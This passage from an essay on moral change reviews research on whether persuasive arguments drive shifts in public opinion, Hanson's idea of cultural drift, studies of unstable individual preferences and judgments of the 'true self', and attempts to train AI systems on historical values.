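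The 2025 study extended the theory to 33 issues in 94 societies, using surveys that began in the 1980s. Across all 33, the correlation between argument advantage and change in opinion was 0.63, so argument advantage accounted for about 40 per cent of the variation. In separate analyses of two smaller sets of issues, the correlations were 0.87 and 0.54. Opinion tended to move fastest on the same issues in the earlier and later parts of the period, which would be surprising if each step were independent of the last. Different groups of countries also showed similar changes, but countries share films, campaigns and treaties. As with the spread of abolition, the similarity is therefore weaker evidence than it would be if the countries had changed independently.

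The theory clearly failed on the issue of whether legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens. Support for equal rights fell, even though harm, fairness and liberty strongly favour them. Strimling and colleagues suggest that this happened because migration increased and people worried about its social and economic effects, which the theory leaves out.

The Republican reversal on same-sex marriage is also difficult to explain with the model, in which conservatives keep moving towards the argument-advantaged opinion as long as liberals support it more than they do. The model has no mechanism that would make support fall in one party while it holds steady in the other. It also assumes that people meet at random, whereas partisans mostly listen to their own side. Gallup notes that the decline came as conservative leaders pushed back against diversity programmes. Strimling and his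 colleagues allow for events that temporarily disturb a trend, so a short decline could be consistent with their theory, but one that lasted for decades would be strong evidence against it.

### Do the arguments change minds?

A correlation between arguments and opinions does not show that the arguments came first. Perhaps people accept same-sex marriage for other reasons, such as having a gay friend, and then find that fairness supports it. In the 2025 study, the researchers measured argument advantage after most of the change in opinion had taken place. Greeks and Americans gave almost identical ratings, as did older and younger people, so the ratings do not just reflect the outlook of one group. But the researchers acknowledge that nobody has directly tested whether argument advantages stay the same over time.

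This matters when applying the theory to abolition. Planters also argued from harm, predicting that freed people would sink into misery, though we now find it obvious that harm and fairness count against slavery. Respondents in 1780 who believed the planters might have rated the arguments as more evenly balanced. The theory might then have predicted slower change, and it would not explain how people came to see that the planters were wrong.

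Opinion trends could also arise because the makeup of the population changes, without anybody being persuaded. In *Cognitive ability and ideology join forces in the culture war*, Eriksson and colleagues (2023) adjusted for age, education, income and several other characteristics. Argument advantage still had a correlation of 0.79 with trends in support for 35 policies. Jansson and Strimling add that opinion has moved too quickly for the replacement of older generations to explain it.

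They also tested persuasion directly, in an experiment with 375 Americans. Participants rated their agreement with nine moral positions on a scale from −100 to 100. About a week later they rated the same positions again, after reading arguments based on harm and fairness, arguments based on loyalty, authority and purity, or no arguments. Some positions were liberal, such as support for universal healthcare, and others were not, such as a ban on pornography.

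| Average change in agreement | No arguments | Loyalty, authority and purity | Harm and fairness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Liberals | −3.3 | −5.5 | +5.6 |
| Conservatives | −3.5 | +4.5 | +5.7 |

The theory requires this pattern, and because Jansson and Strimling assigned the arguments at random, the result is evidence that the arguments caused the changes in opinion. The effects were small, with type of argument and ideology together explaining about 5 per cent of the variation between participants. The experiment measured opinions immediately after people read the arguments, so it cannot show whether the changes lasted.

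Outside an experiment, people choose their own arguments. PsyPost's *New research shows people shift moral arguments to fit their stance* describes work by Thekla Morgenroth and colleagues on debates about women's bodily autonomy. They found that people often appeal to harm strategically rather than sincerely. Strategic arguments can still persuade an audience, so this finding does not refute Strimling's theory. It does mean that researchers cannot learn why people hold an opinion just by recording the reasons people give.

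Strimling told Nautilus, a science magazine, that effective arguments move opinion only if people are discussing the question. A regime that bans discussion of same-sex relations could therefore prevent opinion on them from changing.

### Hanson's cultural drift

In *Beware Cultural Drift* (2024), the economist Robin Hanson argues that much recent change in values is drift, meaning change that nothing corrects. People once lived in many small cultures, and war, famine and disease tended to eliminate those with harmful norms. Today a few large cultures share most of their norms and are rich and peaceful enough to survive bad ones. Norms still change, often because activists promote new ones, but there is much less selection against harmful changes. Hanson's main example of the danger is falling birth rates.

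Strimling and his colleagues use "drift" to mean a steady push in one direction, while Hanson uses it to mean change that no longer responds to whether a norm helps a culture survive. The two ideas are compatible, since an argument can persuade nearly everyone even if accepting it harms their society. Hanson could point to the 2025 study, in which support for the idea that people should marry to have children fell faster than support for almost any other opinion. The theory attributes the fall to the weakness of the arguments for that idea, but Hanson would also want to know how the change affects the next generation.

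Opinion surveys can therefore provide evidence against a pure random walk without providing evidence against Hanson's view. To test his view, researchers would have to follow societies with different norms for generations and see which ones flourish. Few independent cultures now remain to compare, which is part of his complaint.

Even if Hanson is right about the causes, survival is a poor measure of moral progress, as the long history of slavery shows. A preferentist can care about a culture's survival because its members want their way of life to continue, but must weigh that wish against others, including the wishes of anyone the culture mistreats. Hanson gives us a reason not to trust a trend merely because it exists, but no reason to prefer the norms that older forms of selection left behind.

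### When one person changes her answer

Pollsters usually question different people each time, so their results reveal little about how any one person's views changed. In *Moral Change or Noise?*, Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025) questioned the same people repeatedly over up to two weeks. In each session, participants considered 60 pairs of imaginary kidney patients and chose which patient in each pair should receive the only available kidney. The patients differed in eight ways, including the years of life they would gain, how many children depended on them, how much they used to drink and how many violent crimes they had committed.

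Six of the pairs came up twice in every session, in varying order and layout so that participants would not recognise them. Of the 1,410 participants, 404 passed the attention checks and completed at least three sessions. On average, they changed their answers to the repeated pairs about 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. They changed their answers most often when each patient had several advantages over the other.

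A participant who completed all five sessions saw each repeated pair ten times. Suppose one participant chooses patient A eight times in the first four sessions and patient B both times in the last. Another chooses B once in the first session and once in the fourth, and A the other eight times. Both gave their usual answer 80 per cent of the time, but the first seems to have changed her mind, while the second seems to have made two mistakes. However, tiredness builds up over the sessions, so a participant who had stopped paying attention by the fifth could give the same answers as one who had changed her mind.

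Keswani and colleagues ran into the same difficulty with real participants. They estimated how much weight each person gave to the eight features in each session and found that many relied on fewer features over time. They offer two explanations, both of which predict the same choices. These participants may have been tired and looked only at what mattered most to them, in which case their earlier, fuller judgments seem the better guide. Or they may have worked out through practice what they really cared about, in which case we should trust their later judgments.

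Other participants kept using many features, and 153 people were unstable both in their answers and in the weights behind them. AI models trained on these people's choices made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often, on average, than models trained on stable participants' choices. Even this instability may not be due to carelessness. People who took longer over the repeated pairs were less consistent in their answers, as we might expect if they found the choices hard.

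The study covered days rather than decades, and ordinary people making imaginary choices may not behave like doctors. But a longer study would have the same main difficulty. The eight objectives for changing preferences include formal rules for using earlier or later preferences, but we can't tell which rule suits a case until we know why the preference changed. Keswani and colleagues recommend asking people for their reasons as well as their choices. This would help, although people may give reasons that sound better than their real ones.

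Suppose Nora at first counts a patient's violent crimes against him but ignores them by the fifth session. People who think criminals deserve the same medical care as anyone else will probably say she has learned something, while those who think a criminal record should count will find it easier to believe she was tired.

### The changes we approve of

Psychological experiments suggest that people judge changes this way. In *Value Judgments and the True Self*, Newman, Bloom and Knobe (2014) asked participants whether a person's behaviour reflected who he really was, "deep down". Participants tended to say that his true self had emerged when he changed for the better, but were less likely to say so when he changed for the worse.

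In a second study, liberal and conservative participants disagreed about which changes were good, and each group tended to attribute the changes it approved of to a person's true self.

A third study tested one possible explanation, that people identify the true self with feelings rather than beliefs, or the reverse. It used two versions of a character called Mark. In one, he believes homosexuality is wrong but is attracted to men. In the other, he believes it is acceptable but feels uneasy about same-sex couples. Participants tended to identify Mark's true self with whichever side fitted their own moral views, rather than consistently with his feelings or his beliefs.

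These experiments concern the true self, not moral preferences in general, and they do not show that authenticity always depends on who is judging. Changes for the better may in fact involve more reflection than changes for the worse. But the findings are a warning to anyone who tries to separate legitimate changes of mind from arbitrary ones. If a neutral preferentist's opinion of how a preference arose depends on whether she likes that preference, she is no longer neutral and has not noticed.

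People can make the same mistake about American opinion on same-sex marriage. Supporters may describe the rise in support before 2022 as learning and the later fall among Republicans as obedience to party leaders. Opponents can say that social pressure produced the rise and that people have now begun to speak honestly. Each side is making a factual claim that could be partly right, but each sees manipulation only in the change it dislikes.

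One precaution is to judge the process without knowing its result. An assessor could see how long Nora took, what she read and whether she contradicted herself within a session, but not which patients she came to favour. When the result is already widely known, as with public events, we can at least ask whether we would accept the same evidence if opinion had moved the other way. This protects a neutral judge from her own bias, but she still has to decide which kinds of process to trust.

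### Training AI on past values

Some computer scientists have tried to teach AI systems the pattern of moral change. In *ProgressGym*, Qiu, Zhang and colleagues (2024) worried that systems trained on present opinion would entrench present mistakes. They trained 18 language models on texts from the thirteenth to the twenty-first century, two models for each century, and used them as stand-ins for the people of each period. They then tested whether other AI systems could keep up with the changing values or anticipate later ones.

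In the test of anticipation, a system scored well if its values were close to those of later centuries. Qiu and colleagues chose this measure partly to avoid assuming which direction moral progress takes. But under this measure, any later change counts as progress, which is the error behind the random-walk challenge. A system trained on fifteenth-century values could score well for predicting the moral outlook that accompanied the Atlantic slave trade.

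The results were also tentative. Methods that extended past changes in a straight line never ranked first, and the researchers warn that their models reflect historical values only weakly. Nearly all the texts are in English.

Qiu and other colleagues later studied the danger of entrenchment more directly. *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) reports that the diversity of ideas in people's conversations with ChatGPT fell after the release of new versions. This drop is consistent with people and AI systems reinforcing one another's opinions, but does not prove that this was the cause. Work on changing preferences, such as the kidney study, has not supplied a measure of moral progress either. Smart, Ahmed and colleagues reviewed 94 papers from 2016 to 2024 on aligning AI with human values in *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), and found that most leave values undefined and rely heavily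 on preferences instead.

### Which trends are improvements?

We can easily forget the need for a standard when we welcome most of the trends under discussion. The 2025 study of 94 societies includes trends we do not welcome. The table gives the change in the odds that a person holds each opinion, calculated from the study's estimates.

| Opinion | Societies with data | Change in odds per decade |
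|---|---|---|
| Homosexuality can be justified | 92 | Up 90% |
| Keeping money one has found can be justified | 16 | Up 40% |
| Parents beating their children can be justified | 35 | Up 15% |
| Legal immigrants should have the same rights as citizens | 25 | Down 21% |
| Adultery can be justified | 37 | Down 22% |
| People should follow traditional gender roles | 42 | Down 32% |

Surveys like these can show a direction, and persuasion experiments can give some evidence of a cause, but neither can show which rows describe improvements. Someone who, like Huemer, infers moral truth from long-term trends may reply that a few decades are too short and that growing tolerance of beating children is a temporary setback. That may be so, but they would be calling it a setback because they already think that beating children is wrong.

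A normative preferentist can judge some of the trends in the table by asking what the people affected want, provided she counts them all equally. Gay people generally want to live without condemnation, immigrants want the rights their neighbours have, and children do not want to be beaten. She can therefore welcome the first trend and regret the third and fourth. But the surveys record what adults think about beating children, so she has to find out what the children want another way.
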